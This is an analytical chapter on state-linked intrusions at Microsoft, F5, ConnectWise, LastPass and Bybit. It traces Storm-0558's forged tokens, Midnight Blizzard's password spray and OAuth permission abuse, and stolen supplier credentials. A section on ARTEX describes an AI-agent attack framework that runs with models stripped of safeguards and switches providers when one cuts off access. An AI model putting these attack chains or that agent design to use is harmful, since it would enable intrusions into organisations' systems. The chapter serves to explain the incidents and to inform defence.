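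The link between Storm-0558 and the Aurora and RSA hacks is less firm than some of the board's wording suggests. In describing the group, the board reports only that Google connected at least one "entity" tied to Storm-0558 to those hacks, without saying whether this was a person, a company or something else. In its findings, however, it writes of "multiple attempts by the threat actor", including Aurora and RSA, as if the identity were settled. The connection is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the board doesn't set out the evidence from Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services. Microsoft says with high confidence that Storm-0558 operates as a distinct group, which need not conflict with Google's finding, since groups can share people or split over the years.

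### The board's verdict and Microsoft's response

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Several of its reasons follow from the errors that Microsoft described. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, finished automating the process or set up an alert for old ones. The forged tokens would not have opened any organisation's mailboxes if Microsoft had properly checked which system a key belonged to. If Microsoft had looked for tokens that its own login system hadn't made, it might well have caught the group without a customer's help.

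All of that holds however the group obtained the key. These measures would have made the stolen key useless or exposed its use, but they might not have stopped the theft. Microsoft's protection of the key must have failed somewhere, but nobody knows where, so it is unclear which precaution would have kept the key safe.

Besides the technical errors, the board criticised Microsoft's security culture as inadequate. It noted that other large cloud providers reported having defences that Microsoft lacked. It also said Microsoft had drifted away from a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then the company's chief software architect, told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan with dates for improving security, and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

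The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to each signing key and keep the log while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and revoked it in 2023, so under this rule it would have kept records from 2016 until at least 2025. With those records, Microsoft might have been able to tell whether the key was stolen remotely or by an insider.

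Microsoft started a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. In May 2024 Microsoft (2024) set out its commitments alongside the board's recommendations, including replacing keys automatically and storing them in dedicated hardware. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, repeated the verdict in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had given too little priority to security, but wrote that he had seen "significant effort" to deal with its ageing systems. The programme was still running in July 2026, when Microsoft published another progress report, *Securing our future* (2026).

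## Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to Microsoft's source code, 2023–2024

In late November 2023 Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign, got into Microsoft's systems by guessing the password of an old test account. The group had viewed some of Microsoft's source code three years earlier. This time it read senior executives' email and used what it found there to reach source code again.

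Microsoft had logs showing how Midnight Blizzard got into the mailboxes, so this step is far better documented than Storm-0558's theft of the signing key. Microsoft has published much less about how the group got from the mailboxes to the source code.

### One guessed password

The group used a password spray, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid the locks that login systems often impose after repeated failures. According to Microsoft, the group was especially careful, targeting a limited number of accounts, making few attempts on each and sending them through residential proxies, which relay traffic through internet addresses that ordinary users also have. The addresses changed so often that a list of known hostile ones would have been of little use to a defender.

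One of the guesses matched the password of an account in a test tenant (a tenant is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and settings). The account had no multi-factor authentication, so the password was enough to log in. Microsoft says its current rules would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today, which implies that it had not applied those rules to all its existing tenants. Microsoft doesn't say how old the tenant was or why it was still running.

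SolarWinds could only suspect password guessing in its own case, but at Microsoft the logs settled the matter.

### Why a test system could open corporate email

The intruders used an OAuth application to get from an account in a test tenant to executives' mail, which such an account should not be able to reach. OAuth is an open standard that lets a program use someone's data without knowing that person's password.

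Suppose Dana at Marlow wants a scheduling program to find free hours in her calendar. If she gave it her password, it could do anything she can. With OAuth, she logs in herself and approves the program's request to see her calendar, and the program receives a token that only lets it see the calendar. An administrator can also approve a program for the whole company, such as one that copies everyone's mail to an archive at night. That program logs in with its own secret, so no employee has to enter a password or a code from a phone.

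Such a program can belong to one tenant and have permissions in another. This lets a software maker offer one application to thousands of customers, but whoever controls the application in its home tenant can also use its permissions in the other tenants. An old test application in Microsoft's test tenant had extensive permissions in the corporate tenant, where Microsoft's staff have their email.

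By Microsoft's account, the intruders then did the following:

1. They used the test account to take over the old test application.
2. They created more OAuth applications of their own.
3. They created a new user account, which they used to approve these applications in the corporate environment.
4. Through the old test application, they gave the new ones a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes.
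5. They logged in to Exchange Online as the new applications and collected mail.

Microsoft doesn't say exactly how the intruders took over the test application. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, infers that they added their own login secret, which would have let them log in as the application. He told The Stack, a technology publication, that the role they granted in the fourth step lets an application read every user's inbox without those users logging in to it. The extra applications also gave the group a backup way in. Microsoft points out that intruders who control such applications can keep their access even after they lose the account they started with.

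The old test application must have been very powerful, because it could give permissions to other applications as well as use its own. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* names the permission this would have required. Wiz notes that Microsoft doesn't say in which tenant the intruders created their new applications, and assumes they used the test tenant because Microsoft would have watched the corporate one closely. That assumption is doubtful, since the intruders did change the corporate environment when they gave their applications access to mail.

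Nobody outside Microsoft knows why a test application had such permissions. Astrix Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, suggests one way it could happen. A programmer builds an application in a test tenant, gets it approved in the main tenant to check that it works across both, and then forgets to delete the test copy. This is only a guess about Microsoft, but such a mistake wouldn't require unusual carelessness.

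Microsoft said no vulnerability in its products was involved. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also found no sign of a zero-day or any other software flaw. It blamed the way Microsoft had set up its own tenants, and said the same could have happened to any Microsoft customer.

### Whose mail the intruders read

Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion on 19 January. It said the group had got into a "very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts and taken some messages and attached documents. The accounts belonged to members of the senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other areas. Microsoft would not say how many accounts the group had got into. If Robbins is right about the role, the group could have opened any mailbox in the corporate tenant, so the small number reflects what the group wanted to read.

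The intruders first looked for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft tracks the group and publishes warnings about it, and the company's security staff presumably discussed it by email. If the group learned which of its methods Microsoft had recognised, it could stop using them.

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The team found it by reviewing records of how programs had been fetching mail, using what it already knew about the group's habits. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, says the company removed the group's access to the mailboxes on about 13 January.

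### From stolen email to source code

The intrusion continued after the group lost that access, because it still had copies of the emails. On 8 March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the emails to get, or try to get, into other systems. It had reached some of the company's source-code repositories and internal systems.

The emails contained secrets such as passwords, certificates and authentication keys, some of which customers and Microsoft had sent to each other. For example, a customer asking for help with a broken connection might include the password so that an engineer can test it. The password then stays in the engineer's mailbox and works for anyone who finds it until someone changes it.

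Microsoft already ran automated checks to keep secrets out of its source code, where the same group had looked for them in 2020. It hasn't said whether it checked email in a similar way at the time.

The group also went back to guessing passwords. Microsoft said that the volume of some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, rose as much as tenfold in February from January's already large volume. This figure counts attempts, not successful break-ins. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*, reported that the company was still trying to evict the intruders. Microsoft warned in an amended notice to investors that "further unauthorized access may occur".

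Microsoft's public statements about what the intruders reached changed between January and March.

| System | 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | Access to some repositories |
| Internal systems | Corporate email only | Access to some others |
| Customers' systems | No evidence of access to "customer environments" | No evidence that customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft had been compromised |
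| Production systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned as such |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |

The two statements about source code could both be accurate. The March statement doesn't include a date for the access, so the intruders may have opened the repositories after 19 January, or they may have done so earlier and Microsoft had not yet noticed.

The change in wording about production is harder to interpret. The March assurance covers only customer-facing systems, so it is narrower than the January one. A production environment also includes machines that customers never deal with directly, such as those that hold signing keys. Microsoft may have seen no need to repeat the rest, and there is no public sign that the group reached its AI systems or signing keys. But Microsoft issued the January denial before it knew the group had accessed source code, so the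 denial is weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

Microsoft has added little since. Its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for the year to June 2025, describes the access to repositories and internal systems in the past tense and warns that the group could still use the information it obtained.

### What happened to Microsoft's customers

On 2 April 2024 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to deal with the theft, and it published the order nine days later. The order, *ED 24-02* (2024), says the group had taken correspondence between agencies and Microsoft, and was using login details from stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, access to customers' systems. It calls this a "grave and unacceptable risk".

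The directive required agencies to immediately replace any password or key they knew or suspected the group had. By 30 April they also had to check the login records for those accounts and work out what all their stolen correspondence contained. Microsoft agreed to tell them which of the emails held secrets. CISA doesn't say how many agencies were affected. The order did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't show what, if anything, the group took from their correspondence.

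Microsoft kept notifying customers for months. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported in late June that Microsoft was telling more of them that the group had their emails. Several organisations then described what had happened to them, most of them in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024).

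| Organisation | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | The group used a stolen login to enter a test environment for one second |
| US Agency for Global Media | The group may have taken some data, but no sensitive personal or security data, according to the agency |
| Peace Corps | Microsoft notified it, and it says it dealt with the weakness |
| Texas state agencies and public universities | The breach exposed more than a dozen of them |
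| UK Home Office | It reported a data breach but said its own systems were unaffected |

The Veterans Affairs case is the clearest example of how the group used the secrets. Officials said the group found one set of credentials in the emails and used it around January to log in to a test environment that the department kept in Microsoft's cloud. They thought the group was checking whether the credentials worked, probably because it planned a larger break-in. Microsoft told the department in March, and the department changed the credentials.

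In this case, the group got into a customer's environment hosted by Microsoft. That doesn't quite contradict the March statement, because the intruders used the customer's valid login and did not break into the service itself. But customers may not care much about the difference if an intruder reads their mail with a stolen password.

Britain's Home Office reported the hack to the data protection regulator on 2 May 2024 as a nation-state attack on a supplier, according to The Record, which obtained a description of the report under freedom of information law. The regulator decided no further action was necessary, according to ITPro's *Home Office rebuffs claims Russian threat actors accessed emails after Microsoft hack*.

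CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine others (The Hacker News, 2026). According to HSToday, a homeland-security publication, CISA judged that this one had achieved its objectives. That suggests the agencies finished their checks, but it doesn't show what they found.

### The same group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Microsoft also said in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard had been targeting other organisations, which it did not name. That month, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and cloud services to businesses, told investors that it believed the same group had accessed its email.

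Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the notice. HPE was told of the intrusion on 12 December 2023. Its investigation found that the group had been taking data since May 2023 from a small percentage of its mailboxes, belonging to staff in cybersecurity, sales and marketing ("go-to-market"), business divisions and other roles. The theft at HPE therefore began about six months before the one at Microsoft, and in both cases the group read the mail of security staff.

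HPE learned in June 2023 that an intruder had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, but it did not learn of the email theft for another six months. It concluded that the two thefts were probably part of the same activity. An HPE spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the mailboxes ran on Microsoft software, but would not say who had alerted the company. HPE could not say whether the intrusion was connected to the one at Microsoft.

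The only details that have since emerged about the stolen email concern personal data. BleepingComputer (2025) reported that in January 2025 HPE began writing to at least 16 people whose Social Security, driving licence or credit card numbers the group had taken. According to TechRadar's *HPE starts contacting victims of 2023 Russian cyberattack*, HPE has said that the intruders used "a compromised account". HPE has not said how they got control of it.

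HPE has not reported any theft of source code, keys or product designs. Its case is a second example of the group reading a technology company's email for a long time, but it provides no evidence about the theft of more closely guarded assets.

### An easy way in and an unidentified target

The first stage of the Microsoft breach can be explained without a recruited insider. Microsoft traced it from the guessed password to the mailboxes, and each step accounts for the next. The company hasn't explained how the group chose the few accounts it tried, so an employee could in principle have pointed them out, but a group with inside help would have had little need to guess a password. The evidence against inside help is stronger here than in the Storm-0558 case, where nobody knows how the key left Microsoft.

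The second stage is less certain because Microsoft hasn't said which secret gave access to which system. But stolen credentials are enough to explain it, and the employees who had put them in emails didn't know they were helping the attackers.

Nearly all of this account comes from Microsoft's own statements. Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of misleading statements when the March update appeared. Four days after that update, Microsoft corrected its mistaken account of how Storm-0558 got the signing key. Its account of the email theft is more credible, because it describes what the company's logs recorded and is embarrassing to the company. Its assurances about what the group did not reach deserve more caution, because it had to revise its assurance about source code within two months.

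The case is strong evidence that a state group can get from a neglected test account to the email of a large technology company's executives, remotely and without a zero-day. The intruders mainly needed patience and knowledge of how Microsoft's permissions work. Good protection on the executives' own accounts would not have helped, because the intruders never had to log in to them.

The breach is much weaker evidence about the theft of a firm's most valuable assets. A Microsoft spokesman would not tell Bajak what source code the group had accessed, or what the access would let it do. The repositories might have held code for logins, or internal tools that thousands of employees could open. If Microsoft still held its earlier view that its security did not depend on keeping its code secret, even important code may not have had special protection. The term "internal systems" is even vaguer.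 Tom Kellermann of the security company Contrast Security warned that the Russians could now attack Microsoft's customers through its products, as they had done with SolarWinds. Microsoft has not reported any such attack, but outsiders cannot tell from its statements how close the group came to being able to carry one out.

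## F5 and ConnectWise: intrusions at suppliers of infrastructure software

Some technology firms attract state intruders because their products run inside other organisations' networks. The group behind the SolarWinds campaign exploited this by tampering with an update, but intruders can also use simpler methods.

Suppose that Marlow, the invented payroll firm, puts another company's device in front of its payroll service to direct traffic and keep strangers out. An intruder who steals the device's source code can search it for flaws, and stealing the maker's notes on unfixed flaws as well would save much of the searching. Any flaw would also work against other customers with the same device. Marlow also pays a company to back up its staff's email, and that company holds a credential that opens Marlow's mailboxes. An intruder who steals the credential can open the mailboxes without finding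 a flaw.

The first method resembles the 2025 intrusion at F5, in which a state intruder took source code and flaw reports. The second was used against ConnectWise in October 2026, and there were earlier cases. Microsoft (2025) described how the Chinese group Silk Typhoon stole API keys, which programs use to log in to each other, and entered the systems of the affected supplier's customers. Most of the known victims were state and local governments and IT firms.

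### What the intruders took from F5

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect the traffic to an organisation's applications. Government agencies and Fortune 500 companies rely on these products, according to *Threat Brief* by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 counted more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems that outsiders could reach over the internet, though those systems were not necessarily vulnerable.

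F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 but delayed disclosing it until 15 October at the request of the US Department of Justice, according to The Hacker News (2025), which cited F5's notice to investors. In the meantime, F5 hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). F5 called the intruders' access "long-term" and "persistent" but did not say when it began or how they got in.

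The intruders reached F5's development systems for BIG-IP and the systems where its engineers keep technical knowledge, according to Ireland's cyber security agency, NCSC Ireland. They downloaded parts of the BIG-IP source code and details of unpublished vulnerabilities that F5 was still investigating. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that they took data on how some customers had set up their F5 products.

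The vulnerability details were probably the most useful part of the stolen material in the short term. Sophos' *F5 network compromised* warned that the intruders might turn them into working exploits. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, exploiting a BIG-IP system could give an intruder the passwords and API keys stored on it and a way into the rest of the customer's network.

According to TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack*, F5 said that it had "no knowledge of undisclosed critical or remote code vulnerabilities" and wasn't aware of anyone exploiting its undisclosed flaws. If that is right, the stolen files described only less severe flaws, though intruders can sometimes combine these to do serious damage. F5 also released security updates for BIG-IP and several other products, but 67 days after it learned of the breach. During that time, the intruders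 knew about flaws that customers did not.

The stolen code will stay useful for longer, because the intruders can look for flaws that F5 hasn't found. Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025) passed on to suppliers CISA's warning that the code could give the intruders a technical advantage against F5's products. When F5 disclosed the breach, the UK NCSC saw no indication that anyone had used it to enter a customer's network.

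### Whether anyone changed F5's software

Customers also needed to know whether the intruders had altered BIG-IP's code as well as copied it. F5 was urging them to install updates, and after SolarWinds they had reason to wonder whether those updates contained malicious code.

F5 says in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* that it has no evidence that anyone modified its source code or the systems that build and release its software. Two security research firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed and supported that assessment. The assurance is more convincing because it covers the build systems, since a check of the stored source code alone would have missed the kind of tampering that happened at SolarWinds. It still depends on how much evidence survived a long intrusion, and F5 hasn't said how far back its records go.

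Lowenstein Sandler reports that the investigators, including Mandiant and CrowdStrike, found no sign that the intruders had entered F5's customer databases, financial systems or support-case system. The intruders still took some customer data, which was presumably in engineers' documents, much as customers' passwords had ended up in the mailboxes of Microsoft's staff.

F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but named no country. The attribution to China came from Bloomberg News, which cited people familiar with the matter. TechRepublic noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later wrote that the intrusion "has been attributed" to a China-based espionage group, but its summary isn't an independent investigation. The group was plausibly Chinese, but F5's public statements don't establish this.

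### One credential for every ConnectWise customer

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for smaller organisations. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, copies those organisations' email, files and chats so they can recover the data after an accident or attack.

Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains the arrangement the attackers exploited. An administrator at each organisation approves the backup application in its tenant, which lets the application read and write data there with its own credential. Anyone who holds that credential can enter every tenant that has approved the application.

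Midnight Blizzard had used similar permissions to open Microsoft's mailboxes, but it first had to find a forgotten test application that should never have had them. ConnectWise's application, by contrast, needed broad access to work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps pointed out that multi-factor authentication doesn't apply to an application's login.

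On 15 October 2026 the intruders, working from a rented server, used the stolen credential to enter one tenant after another. According to Huntress, a security company that monitors many of these organisations, this took place between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC. Hours earlier, in one tenant, the intruders had used another ConnectWise application to gain the role of global administrator, which controls nearly everything in a tenant. Within about five minutes they had added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own. Those credentials would have worked until 2028, so the intruders could have returned after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one.

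ConnectWise shut off Cloud Backup's access at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, nearly two days after the main sweep began, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. It took two related services offline about eight hours later. The company warned that this only prevented new connections and did not undo changes inside a customer's tenant. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* reported that ConnectWise could not check for such changes itself because it has no view into those tenants.

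On 25 October ConnectWise said that its backup archives were still encrypted and isolated, with no sign of compromise, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. It planned to let its partners start restoring data the next day. The data could have been exposed even if the archives were safe, because the stolen credential could open the live mailboxes they were copied from.

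ConnectWise has not publicly explained how the intruders got the credential. A state group had apparently targeted the company before. SC Media's *Cyberattack on ConnectWise believed to be nation-state threat actor* reports that in May 2025 ConnectWise disclosed that a suspected state actor, which it did not name, had affected "a very small number" of customers of ScreenConnect, its remote-access product.

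### Microsoft's case against Storm-0940

On 21 October Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise breach to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft (2024) had reported that the group had been active since at least 2021, often got in by guessing passwords, and targeted think tanks, governments, law firms and defence companies in North America and Europe. The activity Huntress saw in October fits that description, since the address behind the main sweep had also been used to try to guess passwords at four law firms on the two preceding days.

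ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, agreed that a China state-aligned group was responsible, but his company relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so this is not fully independent confirmation. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) also reports the Chinese embassy's reply that China "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Microsoft knows of no other company's name for the group it calls Storm-0940, which makes Microsoft's judgement harder to compare with anyone else's.

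Reports of the attack contain several large numbers, which are easy to confuse.

| Number | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Microsoft | Organisations the group targeted, from as early as September 2026 |
| 327 accounts at 8 organisations | Microsoft | Targets of password guessing between 10 and 14 October, none of it successful |
| More than 2,250 | Microsoft | Tenants the group tried to enter after the ConnectWise breach |
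| Almost 1,000 | Huntress | Tenants with sign-in activity from the intruders' address |
| More than 300 | Huntress | Tenants in that group where a sign-in succeeded |
| 162 | Huntress | Tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by 16 October |

None of these figures is a count of thefts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as cautioning that a successful sign-in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated". Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised.

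It did say that most of the targeting failed, but the group "achieved privileged cloud persistence at many organizations in a brief time". Privileged persistence means powerful access that can outlast an attempt to remove the intruder, for example through the credentials valid until 2028. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

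### What ARTEX did and what people did

Storm-0940 ran much of this campaign with ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that red teams carry out. A user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026. It works through AI agents, language models that can run other programs and act on the results.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* and the Japanese technology site @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* summarise Microsoft's description of how it works:

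1. A person defines which targets to attack.
2. A model breaks the job into objectives that the program can check.
3. A "planner" agent looks at what the program has found so far and issues a short instruction.
4. A "worker" agent carries out the instruction with ordinary hacking tools and records what it finds.
5. The planner chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the program meets its objectives or reaches a set limit.
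6. A "reporter" agent writes up the attack so that a person can reproduce it.

The operator can add more tools and also chooses the AI model, which can be one altered to remove its safeguards. If one provider cuts off access because of a usage limit, ARTEX can switch to another.

Microsoft reported that ARTEX helped Storm-0940 scan targets, guess passwords and misuse applications' credentials. It also wrote that the agents can work from reconnaissance to data theft "with little needed human interaction". That describes what the tool can do, not how often the group's operators stepped in.

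It is also unclear whether ARTEX played any part in stealing the ConnectWise credential. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group used the tool to compromise ConnectWise itself. In the sentence quoted by The Vanguard USA, Microsoft says only that the group used ARTEX against customers' tenants after gaining access.

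Once the group had the credential, signing in to customers' tenants required little intelligence. Huntress saw the sign-ins follow a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and inferred "a script working from a target list". Microsoft says AI agents made the sign-ins. Both accounts can be right, because an agent can run a script, but an ordinary program could have done this part just as well. The group could enter so many organisations mainly because one credential worked in all of them.

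Speed alone was not enough to make the password guessing work. The group made more than 151,000 attempts, an average of about 460 per account, and all failed. Tom's Hardware reports that almost 98% of this activity ran into locked accounts. Midnight Blizzard guessed passwords far more cautiously at Microsoft in 2023, avoided such locks, and succeeded. The comparison is not exact, because the accounts targeted in 2026 may also have had better passwords.

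Microsoft's most quoted figure, 2,900 attempts a minute, probably describes the failed password guessing. Microsoft gave it both for the attempts on 2,250 tenants and for the peak of the guessing on 11 October. Tom's Hardware reports a much slower pace for sign-ins with the stolen credentials, more than 200 in just under four minutes. The guessing can't have produced the privileged access that was gained in less than three hours, although some reports link the two. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* notes that Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from the guessing.

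Speed mattered more in another ARTEX case that Microsoft described in November. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for exposed secrets to taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store keys and passwords. Few security teams could read an alert and respond in that time.

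ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and by default does nothing to hide its activity, so its rapid bursts of requests stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point about attack tools of this kind, but warned that later ones may be stealthier.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists five more groups that have taken up ARTEX despite the noise, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups. Autumn-27 condemned the misuse on 8 October and ended public updates, but copies remained in circulation. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

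### Deep access at one firm, fast access to many

The F5 intrusion is the better evidence about closely held assets. A state intruder spent a long time in the systems where F5 developed its main product, and took source code and details of unfixed flaws. F5's account is more credible because the company admitted this against its own interest, in a formal notice to investors. But outsiders don't know how the intruder got in, so they can't tell which defences failed or completely rule out help from an employee. F5's engineers also needed the code and flaw reports for their daily work, so these were probably easier to reach than a signing key would have been.

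The valuable asset at ConnectWise was the credential. Like Microsoft's stolen signing key, it was short and gave access to the systems of many organisations, and nobody has publicly traced how it left the company. An insider could have copied it as easily as a remote intruder, so its theft is only moderate evidence about remote theft. Its use against customers is strong evidence of what an intruder can do remotely once the credential has been stolen. The impressive speeds apply only to that later stage, and the theft itself may have taken weeks.

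A supplier's credential also limits an intruder to that supplier's customers. Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts on 16 tenants in national security, policy, trade and critical minerals, which look like typical espionage targets. iTnews reports that all the attempts failed, mostly because the organisations didn't use ConnectWise.

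## Engineers' laptops and home computers as a way in

Neither F5 nor ConnectWise has publicly explained how its intruders first got in. In two other cases, investigators traced the breach to one engineer's computer. Someone stole customer backups from the password-manager company LastPass in 2022, and North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

### What an engineer's computer holds

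At Marlow, the invented payroll firm, the intruder read Dana's email with a copied login token. Such a token may work for hours or days. Many services also store a longer-lasting cookie that marks a computer as trusted, so its user can skip the multi-factor check at the next login. Someone who copies that cookie and learns Dana's password can log in as her from another country without facing that check.

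The intruder can also leave the token where it is and send commands through Dana's laptop. This stops working when she closes the lid, but the commands reach the service from her usual machine and internet address, so they look less suspicious.

Engineers' machines are especially useful to an intruder because engineers run the systems that everyone else depends on. Such a machine may hold tokens for the company's cloud account, keys to its code repositories and a history of typed commands, some containing passwords. The UK NCSC warns that whoever controls a device may get stored credentials and security tokens as well as anything the browser displays. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites that warning in its *Penalty Notice* (2025), which fined LastPass £1.2 million and describes the two thefts at the company in detail.

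### LastPass: two computers and three keys

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022 it ran its live service from its own data centres and kept backups in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Anyone who wanted to download and decrypt those backups needed three keys:

- an access key, which opened the cloud storage;
- a backup key, which decrypted the backups, and which LastPass kept in encrypted form among its source code;
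- an unlocking key, which decrypted the backup key.

Four senior engineers kept the unlocking key in their own LastPass work vaults.

The first theft began on a MacBook Pro that LastPass had issued to a software developer. The investigators couldn't tell how the intruder got onto the laptop, because the intruder had taken steps to hide the evidence and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at about the same time. They did learn that the developer completed the multi-factor check himself and the intruder then "tailgated" him into the development environment, much as a stranger might follow an employee through a security door.

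The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source-code repositories there, along with documents on how the environment worked. On 11 August an automatic AWS alert went off because the developer's account had tried commands it had no permission to use. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day.

The stolen code contained passwords and keys, some readable and others, including the backup key, encrypted. LastPass prioritized replacing the readable ones, and by 18 August it had also replaced its AWS access keys. It believed the backup key was still safe because the intruder had not reached the place where its decryption key was stored.

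But on 12 August, the day the investigation opened, an intruder had taken over the home desktop computer of one of the four senior engineers. The engineer ran Plex Media Server, a program for streaming films and music, in a version with a known flaw that let outsiders run commands on the machine. The intruder used that flaw to install a keylogger, which records what someone types. According to the company notice quoted in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer*, the intruder captured the engineer's master password as he typed it after passing the multi-factor check. The intruder then used a trusted-device cookie copied from the computer to skip that check.

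The engineer had linked his personal LastPass account to his work account, as the company encouraged staff to do, so one master password opened both. On 20 August the intruder exported everything in the work vault, including the unlocking key and an access key. LastPass had finished replacing its access keys two days earlier, so the vault presumably held the new ones. The intruder copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September.

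LastPass staff could reach the internal network remotely only from a company laptop, through a VPN with multi-factor authentication. But they could open their work vaults in a browser on any computer, and this engineer's vault contained what an intruder needed to complete the theft.

AWS raised further alerts on 15 and 22 October. LastPass sent the first to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at GoTo, the sister company it was separating from, and there was confusion over who should respond. LastPass's own security team heard about the alerts on 2 November.

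LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), stressed in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that neither of the two thefts from the company involved unauthorised access to production systems. But the company's backups included all customers' vault data, so the intruder had little need to reach those systems. In Britain alone, the theft exposed the email addresses of 1.6 million people, and the intruder took the vaults of 1.2 million. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted, but the website addresses stored with them were not.

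The ICO (2025) said it had found no evidence that the hacker was able to decrypt the passwords. LastPass never holds its customers' master passwords, so the intruder couldn't have stolen them from the company. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* notes that researchers have nonetheless linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Both may be right, because a thief with a copy of a vault can guess at its master password indefinitely, as LastPass warned its customers, and a correct guess would leave no trace at the company.

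Nobody has publicly attributed the LastPass thefts to a state. Toubba wrote that the intruder's identity and motive were unknown, and the ICO had seen no proof that the same people carried out both thefts. LastPass did conclude that information from the first theft was used to help choose the target of the second. The case therefore shows a method that a state could use, but it isn't evidence of what states do. Even a firm link to the cryptocurrency thefts wouldn't settle who was responsible, since both criminals and North Korea steal cryptocurrency.

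### Bybit: from one workstation to production code

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft of 21 February 2025 to North Korea and calls the activity TraderTraitor. The hackers first compromised one of Bybit's suppliers.

Bybit kept much of its money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, several employees had to sign each transfer through Safe{Wallet}, another company's platform. They used a web page that Safe{Wallet} supplied, and whoever controls such a page can display an ordinary transfer but submit a different transaction for signature.

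The hackers got into the laptop of one of the few people at Safe{Wallet} with high-level access to its systems. The company's statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), calls him Developer1. On 4 February he downloaded what looked like a stock-trading simulator to his Mac, probably because someone had persuaded him to. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic, says the program contacted a domain that the hackers had registered two days earlier. By 5 February they were using his session tokens to enter Safe{Wallet}'s AWS account.

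The hackers then tried and failed to register their own multi-factor device on Developer1's account. (heise's *Billion-dollar coup*, a German report, describes these attempts as efforts to create their own AWS account.) Safe{Wallet} required a new multi-factor check every 12 hours, so without their own device they had to keep taking fresh tokens from Developer1's machine and fit their work around his. This slowed them down, but they needed only 12 days.

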